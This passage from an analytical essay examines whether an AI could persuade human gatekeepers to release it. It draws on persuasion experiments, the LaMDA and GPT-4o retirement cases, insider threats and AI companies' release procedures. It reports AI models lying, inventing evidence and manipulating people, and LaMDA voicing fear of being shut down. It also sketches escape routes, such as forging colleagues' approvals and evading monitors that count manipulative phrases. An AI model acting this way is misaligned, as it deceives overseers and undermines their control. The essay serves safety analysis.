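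In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. If the same is true of gatekeepers, the one most at risk of releasing an AI is someone who already half believes that it deserves to be free, or that the safety rules are excessive. If any one gatekeeper can release the AI, it only needs to find that person and persuade them to act. If all of them must agree, it also has to get committed opponents to act, and these experiments found much less effect on the actions of such people.

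### When the AI lies

The AI in a box might also lie. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how lies affected people who were paid for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most quiz takers had a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another person, who earned money by persuading. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. They warned quiz takers that the partner might be human or AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful."

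When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human did. These figures overstate the effect of the false arguments, because quiz takers working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.1%, so they turned roughly one in five right answers into wrong ones. Human persuaders lowered accuracy by about half as much.

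Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mostly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who clearly saw through one of its false arguments, staying at least 80% confident in the right answer, went along with Claude 60.5% of the time after that, down from 72.6%. No similar gap appeared among those who saw through a human partner, which suggests that these people weren't simply more sceptical from the start.

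People trusted the AI less after catching it in a lie, which is encouraging. But Claude had to lie on about half the questions and couldn't choose which ones. An AI that could choose might give excellent advice for months and lie only once, as the politician's AI adviser did in the story about the disloyal colleague. The quiz doesn't show how people would react to a first lie after a long honest record, but they would probably be easier to fool.

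In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the four experiments the researchers allowed it to invent evidence.

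In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version had nearly the same effects, and it almost never refused to promote a conspiracy theory. One person thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, the person put the chance at 99%.

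In both experiments, people rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against them. In the first, their trust in AI also rose more after the AI had misled them than after it had argued against a conspiracy. So a gatekeeper's growing trust in an AI is poor evidence that the AI has been honest.

The third experiment was the same as the second, except that the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. About 15% of the time it refused to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it complied, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context. A project that checks a boxed AI's statements one at a time could miss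 this, because each statement could be correct.

The fourth experiment tested newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23.2, 20.9 and 16.1 points respectively. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to mislead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists a user's request to deceive people. But such instructions and safeguards protect against a dishonest user, and a misaligned AI trying to deceive its gatekeepers would have no reason to follow them.

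Corrections worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. An independent reviewer with the full log could similarly rebut an AI's false claims to a gatekeeper, as long as the reviewer reached her before she acted.

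People were also reluctant to defend publicly what the AI had told them. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, even though private belief had risen by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. Gatekeepers might be similarly cautious about releasing an AI if they had to defend the decision in front of their colleagues.

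### Manipulative tactics and training

A gatekeeper might expect a dangerous AI to use threats, guilt or flattery. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind tested how much such tactics help. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some people talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a Gemini with the same hidden goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive people and didn't tell it to manipulate them. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI.

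In the policy conversations, the first version of Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies. The second version did so in 8.8%. Yet the two versions often did not detectably differ in how many people changed their minds or acted on the AI's advice. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and because the researchers checked many of them, a few could be due to chance.

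So a monitor that counts manipulative phrases could falsely reassure a project. A calm, polite AI may be just as persuasive as one that pleads or threatens, and a guard prepared only for pleas and threats may not notice being persuaded. The effects also varied a good deal by topic and country. The AI did best on investments and worst on health, where people found it repetitive and the cards worked unusually well. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers need to test manipulation in the setting where people will use the AI, but nobody has yet done this for decisions about whether to release an AI.

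Training may help people resist persuasion by AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 274 Americans a roughly 15-minute interactive tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training. These participants predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers and picked the replies that would earn the highest reward. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI that asked for a donation to charity, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a certain hotel.

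The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands. Among those who hadn't taken the tutorial, 32.4% agreed to pay the AI that gave no good reason for wanting their money. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for GPT-4o in a version of this task in which another AI played the target. Testing a boxed AI on simulated gatekeepers may therefore not show how well it would persuade human ones.

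If the tutorial works equally well in all three situations, it would lower the 32.4% to about 22%. In the simple model of independent gatekeepers, if any one of ten people can release the AI, the chance that at least one gives in would fall only from 98% to 91%. If three people must all agree, the chance that they all give in would fall from 3.4% to 1%. Real gatekeepers would presumably start from a much lower figure than people handing over imaginary money, but training would still reduce the risk by a larger proportion when all the gatekeepers must agree.

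The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to the charity as well as to the apparent scam. That would suit a guard whose only job is to refuse, but it would suit Alice less well, because her job is to carry out the AI's good ideas and she would reject some of those too.

### From average shifts to a gatekeeper's decision

The people in these experiments differed from gatekeepers in almost every way that matters. Except for the users of the forum Reddit on whom researchers secretly tested AI persuasion, they were volunteers, and many earned about £12 an hour. Only those who took Fan and colleagues' tutorial had been trained to resist an AI. Few had much warning. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and Costello and colleagues warned participants in a consent form that some information might be inaccurate, but nobody was told that a dangerous AI would try to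 talk them into doing something disastrous. They talked for minutes, they risked a pound, a quiz bonus or an email address, and none of them had the job of saying no.

Most of these differences suggest that a trained gatekeeper would be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found, for instance, that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Other differences favour the AI, which might have months to talk to a gatekeeper and could offer her far more than a survey participant could gain.

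Even if the participants had been real gatekeepers, an average shift in percentage points would not give *p*, the chance of winning over one particular person. Suppose a hundred guards all start at 0 on a 100-point scale of willingness to release the AI, and a guard releases it only on reaching 100. The AI talks to each of them and raises the average by 14 points, about as much as in the contest with the debaters. That could mean every guard moved to 14, so nobody releases the AI and *p* is 0%. It could also mean 14 guards moved to 100 and the other 86 didn't move, so *p* is 14%. If any one of ten such guards could release the AI, the chance of release would be zero in the first case and 78% in the second.

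Real results fall between these extremes. In the first conspiracy experiment, where belief rose by 13.6 points on average, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the theory. A 40-point move would make someone who starts at 50 nearly certain, but it would leave a guard who starts at 5 still more against release than for it. Because Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, their results can't show how many firm opponents would move the much greater distance to near certainty.

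The contest with human experts produced the figure that looks most like a value for *p*. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But someone at 45 on the scale counts as an opponent and needs to move only a few points to count as a supporter. Changing a rating also has no consequences for them, and they can change it back later.

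A rise in the share of people who do something is closer to what a project needs to know, but it can understate or overstate how persuasive an AI is. Suppose 20% of people would sign a petition anyway and 40% sign after talking to an AI. If the AI put nobody off, the rise of 20 percentage points means it persuaded 25% of those who would not otherwise have signed. But those people might all have already liked the cause and never got round to signing, so the AI's chance of persuading a determined opponent could still be close to zero.

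Averages also don't account for how the people are chosen. A careful project would pick its gatekeepers from the most stubborn candidates, so a figure for the general public would probably overstate *p*. Under an any-one rule, an AI that can reach many employees would pick the most persuadable of them. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's final belief would differ depending on which side the AI took. The difference was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 points for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

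## Cases of people won over by AI systems or by other people

Outside the laboratory, people have lost jobs and money, and sometimes lost touch with reality, after conversations with an AI or another person. None of them was guarding a dangerous AI, but their cases can still show what someone will do for an AI, what they will give up, and whether the AI has to be aiming at that result. Frauds and security failures among humans show how safeguards that depend on several people fail.

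### A secret test on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", which the researchers used as their measure of success. They did not tell the members or the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment.

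*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how the system wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and an account published it, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received a model's guess, based on the poster's earlier comments, at their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third, the researchers trained a model on past replies that had earned deltas.

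The first version earned a delta for 17% of its comments, the second for 18% and the third for 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Knowing who the poster was made little difference, although 478 posts are too few to rule out a modest effect. This fits the laboratory evidence that AI models persuade many kinds of people in much the same way.

The 3% includes everyone who replied, even those who gave it little thought. But the second version also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, people who had already earned at least 30 deltas. A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they commented on because somebody later deleted them. If unpersuaded people were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which gives a cruder rate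 of about 8%, still well above the human figure.

Forum members lose nothing by giving a delta, and they go there to have their views challenged. A comment on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that members may expect careful, well-researched arguments to change their minds, and that supplying these is a different skill from raw persuasion. A guard would also know she was talking to an AI, whereas the forum's members never raised the suspicion that the accounts were AI.

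Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the study more weight because it was so unfair, since an AI trying to seize power would presumably be unfair too. Linch compares it with a tamer test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the forum. Those arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones, well below the AI accounts' ranking on the real forum. So laboratory tests may understate what a model can do when nobody restrains it. Even so, Linch's best guess is that AI in the wider world is more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional, because the visible effects of AI persuasion have been so small.

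The accounts used false identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers also lied to the models. According to The Decoder, they told the models that the users had given informed consent, so there was no need to worry about ethics.

The researchers say they read every comment before it appeared to check that it wasn't harmful, so they were gatekeepers in the sense used here. They approved the comment from the invented assault survivor and another arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. Reviewers are a weak check on output they want, and these researchers needed the comments for their experiment, so nobody had to fool them.

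When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university as saying the risks were minimal, although its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said the results would not be published.

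The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers may sometimes skip consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would work and the knowledge is worth it. They must then tell the participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk.

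Realistic tests of gatekeepers face the same difficulty, since a guard who knows that a test is under way will be unusually alert. Unlike the Zurich researchers, an employer can get around this by asking staff in advance to agree to occasional unannounced tests.

### The engineer who found LaMDA a lawyer

Unlike the Reddit users, who did nothing for the AI that persuaded them, Blake Lemoine gave up his job for one. He was a software engineer who had worked for Google's parent company for seven years. In 2022, after exchanging thousands of messages with an unreleased Google chatbot called LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient. CNN (2022) quotes a document he shared with Google's top executives that April, in which he asked LaMDA what it was afraid of. It replied that it had a very deep fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me."

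Lemoine took up LaMDA's cause. He published transcripts of their conversations, and *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he complained to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee about Google's treatment of it. He also invited a lawyer to his home to talk to the chatbot. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him for an attorney and then chose to hire this one, and that he was "just the catalyst". Google suspended him in June and fired him in July for breaking its rules on confidential information, and called his claims "wholly unfounded". By then the lawyer had backed off because, according to Lemoine, major law firms had threatened him.

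Lemoine let an outside lawyer talk to LaMDA, an unreleased system. This was a small release because it gave LaMDA some influence beyond the company. He did it knowingly and thought it was right.

There is no good evidence that LaMDA was aiming at any of this. It was a language model that continued conversations plausibly, and Lemoine's question had prompted it to name a fear. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found AI researchers nearly unanimous that he was wrong. If they were right, a system with no plan and no understanding of its situation still led an employee to break security rules and lose his job, and a system that was trying to gain an ally could presumably do better.

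However, LaMDA did not escape. Convincing Lemoine was not enough, because he had to persuade his managers, who investigated his claims and rejected them. He was also open about his beliefs. An employee with the same beliefs who could copy the model and kept quiet would have been far more dangerous.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google until it parted with them in 2020 and 2021, said they had warned the company that people might come to believe such systems were sentient. A general warning like this evidently doesn't protect everyone.

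### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, its successor. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from that first wave, written from only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

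In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and the protest grew. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with a language model. The checks on this sorting are incomplete, so the figures are approximate. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with the model, 29% the rights of users and 28% the lack of an equal substitute.

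In 976 posts, people asked for the model to be preserved long-term or for a way to use it independently of OpenAI, such as the company publishing its weights. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) made the same request. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who didn't wait for an answer and were using the original to train their own versions. If a model were dangerous, publishing its weights would release it about as completely as possible, because nobody could recall the copies.

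Many of these people were acting for themselves at least as much as for the AI. They had paid for a product they liked and resented losing it, and Lai found that users were more likely to bring up rights in posts complaining about lost choice. Most of them gave only their time. There is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders. OpenAI had trained it to be agreeable, and in April 2025 had withdrawn one update for being too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which is a safety problem in itself.

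The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) said that by the end only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. The company also said that these users' feedback had directly shaped the personality of its next models.

None of these users had the authority to keep the model running, but they put pressure on the people who did, and those people gave way once before holding firm. A committee might therefore face pressure from customers whom the AI has won over, even if the AI persuades none of the members. All the members would feel this pressure at once, so their failures would be correlated.

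### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some users have been harmed much more seriously. Doctors and journalists use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone's delusions begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and most of these people have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often accompany psychosis.

OpenAI has published the broadest estimate of how common such problems might be. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), the company said in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the same share held at a company with 5,000 employees, three or four would show such signs in any week. But the figure includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

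Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions related to AI. The search covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care, and cases were rare, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Such a search would miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots and people who never saw a doctor.

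Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases at Vanderbilt involved someone going through a first episode of psychosis. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm from users and people close to them. Only 32% of the reports mentioned any earlier mental illness, and only 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. A project that screened its gatekeepers for a psychiatric history would therefore have missed most of these people.

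*Slightly super persuasion will do* treats such cases as proof that existing AIs can already recruit humans. It argues that people with AI psychosis act in the interest of an AI, or of a persona it has adopted, and that some wreck their lives and gain only a feeling of importance. The evidence supports only part of this. Of the 185 reports, 102 clearly described delusions, and 47 of those involved a belief that the AI was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 affected people and found discussions of AI sentience in nine of the logs. But believing that an AI is conscious is very different from working for it. Many of the other delusions were about the users themselves. Some users thought they had made a great scientific discovery, such as a way to travel faster than light. One woman in CBS News' *She waited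 for a soulmate who never showed up* expected to meet a partner.

The cases also do not suggest that the chatbots were pursuing a goal. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a vulnerable user's state of mind interacts with two known faults of language models, their tendencies to agree with people and to make things up. In about half of the 102 reports of delusions, the chatbot had endorsed the false belief. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, says that the present evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse, because becoming ill may itself lead someone to start talking to a chatbot all night.

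If chatbots do contribute, their lack of intent is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence could look for the same vulnerabilities on purpose. But it would need a person who could still function at work, and 40% of the 185 reports mentioned a loss of insight that colleagues might well have noticed.

### A meeting with only one real person in it

People have been deceiving and recruiting one another for much longer than AI systems have, and against better safeguards. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud but was reassured by a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that everyone else on the call was fake. After the call,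 the employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

The criminals used AI as a tool, so the case is not evidence of what an AI would choose to do, but it does show how a rule that everyone must agree can fail when only one person is deceived. The employee's first judgement was correct, but the apparent agreement of other people overcame it. Suppose three gatekeepers must all consent to a release, but each learns of the others' consent through a screen that the AI can control. The AI could forge two approvals and try to persuade the third gatekeeper. If each gatekeeper has a 5% chance of agreeing, the risk rises from one in 8,000 to at least one in 20, and probably higher, since the third gatekeeper thinks two trusted colleagues have already said yes.

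Checking the request through a separate channel would have stopped the fraud. The employee discovered it by contacting head office, but only after sending the money. Gatekeepers could protect themselves by meeting in person or by using separate physical keys that can't be operated remotely.

### Trusted insiders and the colleagues who notice them

An attacker does not need to forge approval if real insiders will help. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected lessons from past betrayals. They warn managers against assuming that the problem exists only in other organisations, that background checks will solve it, or that insiders never conspire. Insiders carried out or helped with nearly all the thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium whose circumstances are known.

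One of these thieves was Leonid Smirnov, a long-serving engineer at a Russian nuclear institute. In 1992, as inflation eroded his salary, he took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The institute didn't notice, and police caught him by chance when they arrested some acquaintances of his for a different theft. A background check when he was hired could hardly have predicted this, because his situation changed later. An AI that talks to its gatekeepers for years could wait for a similar change in their lives, or offer help when one comes.

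Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards shot and killed her in 1984, while she was prime minister of India. Both were Sikhs, and she had recently ordered the army into the Golden Temple, Sikhism's holiest shrine. The same grievance turned both guards against her, so having more than one did not protect her.

Colleagues often notice warning signs but say nothing useful about them. The army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Officers who trained with him had noticed his growing extremism, yet his written evaluations praised him. The value of reporting depends on whether people are willing to write down awkward judgements about a colleague.

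These insiders mostly acted out of grievance, conviction or a need for money, and nobody had to talk them out of a firm loyalty. Similarly, in the petition experiments, an AI increased signing mainly among people who already agreed.

### Two-person rules in practice

Nuclear forces try to make a single insider harmless. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers have to turn switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second crew in another launch centre must also send the command. If only one crew has sent it, others can cancel it, so stopping a launch takes far fewer people than starting one.

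The requirement that both people understand the task is easy to overlook. A second person who can't recognise a wrong action wouldn't know to stop it, and anyone supervising Alice would be in that position.

Such a veto may have prevented a nuclear attack during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him down. Historians dispute the details. The story became widely known only about 40 years later, which shows that even an important refusal can remain little known for decades.

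Failures usually come to light sooner. In 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. People skipped several separate checks that the rules required, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined launch officers who had left a blast door open while their partners slept. A year later it suspended about 90 officers at a Montana missile base, all of whom it had selected for reliability, over cheating on proficiency tests. Some had shared the answers, and others had known and kept quiet.

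Researchers have studied the problem more systematically in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses give about 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The second nurse usually confirmed the dose the first nurse stated and hardly ever worked it out independently. Where the rules required a double check, doing one was not clearly linked to fewer errors. Two reviewers of an AI's output could easily fall into the same habit, especially if they both rely on the AI's own summary.

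### Trials that also count refusals

These cases don't show how often deception succeeds, because a $25 million fraud makes the news and an accountant deleting a suspicious message does not. Total losses don't show it either. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing about $2.8 billion to fraudulent business emails in 2024, but nobody knows how many such emails failed. The best success rates come from phishing trials, in which an organisation or research team sends deceptive emails to a known group of people and counts how many click a link.

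*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people. A generic email got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person got 54%, and so did emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. Emails written by the AI and improved by a human got 56%. With about 25 people in each group, these results could easily be off by 15 to 20 percentage points, but the AI's emails clearly did much better than the generic one.

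Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed about 19,500 employees of a California hospital system for eight months. Roughly 10% clicked on a phishing link in the first month, and more than half had clicked at least once by the end. Click rates varied widely with the message. Fewer than 2% fell for a request to update an email password, but about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A person who resists one or more approaches may therefore still fall for another.

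Training lowered employees' failure rate by less than 2 percentage points, a much less encouraging result than that of Fan and colleagues' tutorial. But Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the tutorial, whereas the hospital staff received the emails during the working day, when they were thinking about something else.

A click is a small mistake, and a gatekeeper asked to release an AI would have far more reason to stop and think. These figures are more relevant to deceived release, where the request looks like routine work. Phishing tests also give a rough idea of how often people report suspicious requests. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that 20% of people in simulated phishing exercises reported the email, but only 11% of those who clicked did. If one in five people who refuse a suspicious request report it, and managers always act on the report,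 an AI with a 5% chance of fooling each person would still succeed about a fifth of the time against a large staff.

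## How AI companies decide on release today

Several groups have a say when OpenAI approves a new model, so the procedure is closer to a missile base's than to Yudkowsky's lone guard. But unlike launch officers, who can see the switches in front of them, the people who approve a model mostly see test results. A dangerous model could win approval by behaving well in tests, without having to persuade anyone.

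### Who has to agree

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on the most severe risks from its models. Under this policy, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

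The board committee can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

| Body | Role | Can it release a model alone? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | No | No, since leadership can reject its advice |
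| Leadership | Approves or rejects | Yes, unless the board committee steps in | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees | No | Yes |
| Outside experts | Test and advise | No | No |

This is close to an all-must-agree rule with two members, the leadership and the board committee. It is weaker than the version in the probability model because a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, which it may not do if its members are busy or badly informed. "Leadership" could mean a dozen executives or, in practice, one. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. That is an all-must-agree rule for two people if either can block the other.

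OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, rules out deploying a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, and under what conditions that reasoning might no longer hold.

Persuasion is only a small part of this assessment. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It is mainly worried about election interference and similar campaigns against the public. So the people who approve a model don't get a measure of how easily it could persuade them.

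Crossing a danger threshold does not necessarily prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The label meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself then had to judge whether they were good enough.

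Each company decides only about its own models, so a dangerous kind of model can be released if any one company approves it. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of approving such a model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 23%. The companies also influence one another. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that developers press on despite known problems because they think someone else will if they don't (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

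### Staff get the model first

In November 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article in the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, sets out three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to the public. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and the board committee oversees it.

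During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, which is a partial exception to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers won't keep an AI in a box. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and the output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI continually has teams of its strongest models look for holes in the containment, which is useful as long as those models report what they find.

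At the second stage, staff use the model for real work, with access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. By the definition used here, this is already a release, even though the public hasn't heard of the model yet. Every employee who runs code the model writes or acts on its advice becomes a gatekeeper, with no committee between them and the model. OpenAI monitors all this use, and by default requires staff who use its coding tool to turn on an automatic check for risky actions.

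This stage is useful because it can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before letting staff use the model again. Without the staff stage, the public might have discovered those failures, but the staff who did discover them were using a model that had already passed its tests.

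OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

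A safety case makes it easier for a critic to find the weak step in an argument. It also means everyone whose consent matters reads the same document, so one misleading piece of evidence could lead them all to the same mistake.

### What outsiders can do

Outside testers could reduce that risk by gathering their own evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives them much better access than testers get through a public website. The protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. The assessors can embarrass OpenAI into delaying a model, but the company still decides whether to release it.

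The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, also tests many of the leading models before release. In September 2026, however, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. Because the company can choose whether to consult the institute, the institute cannot veto a release, even if its tests are excellent.

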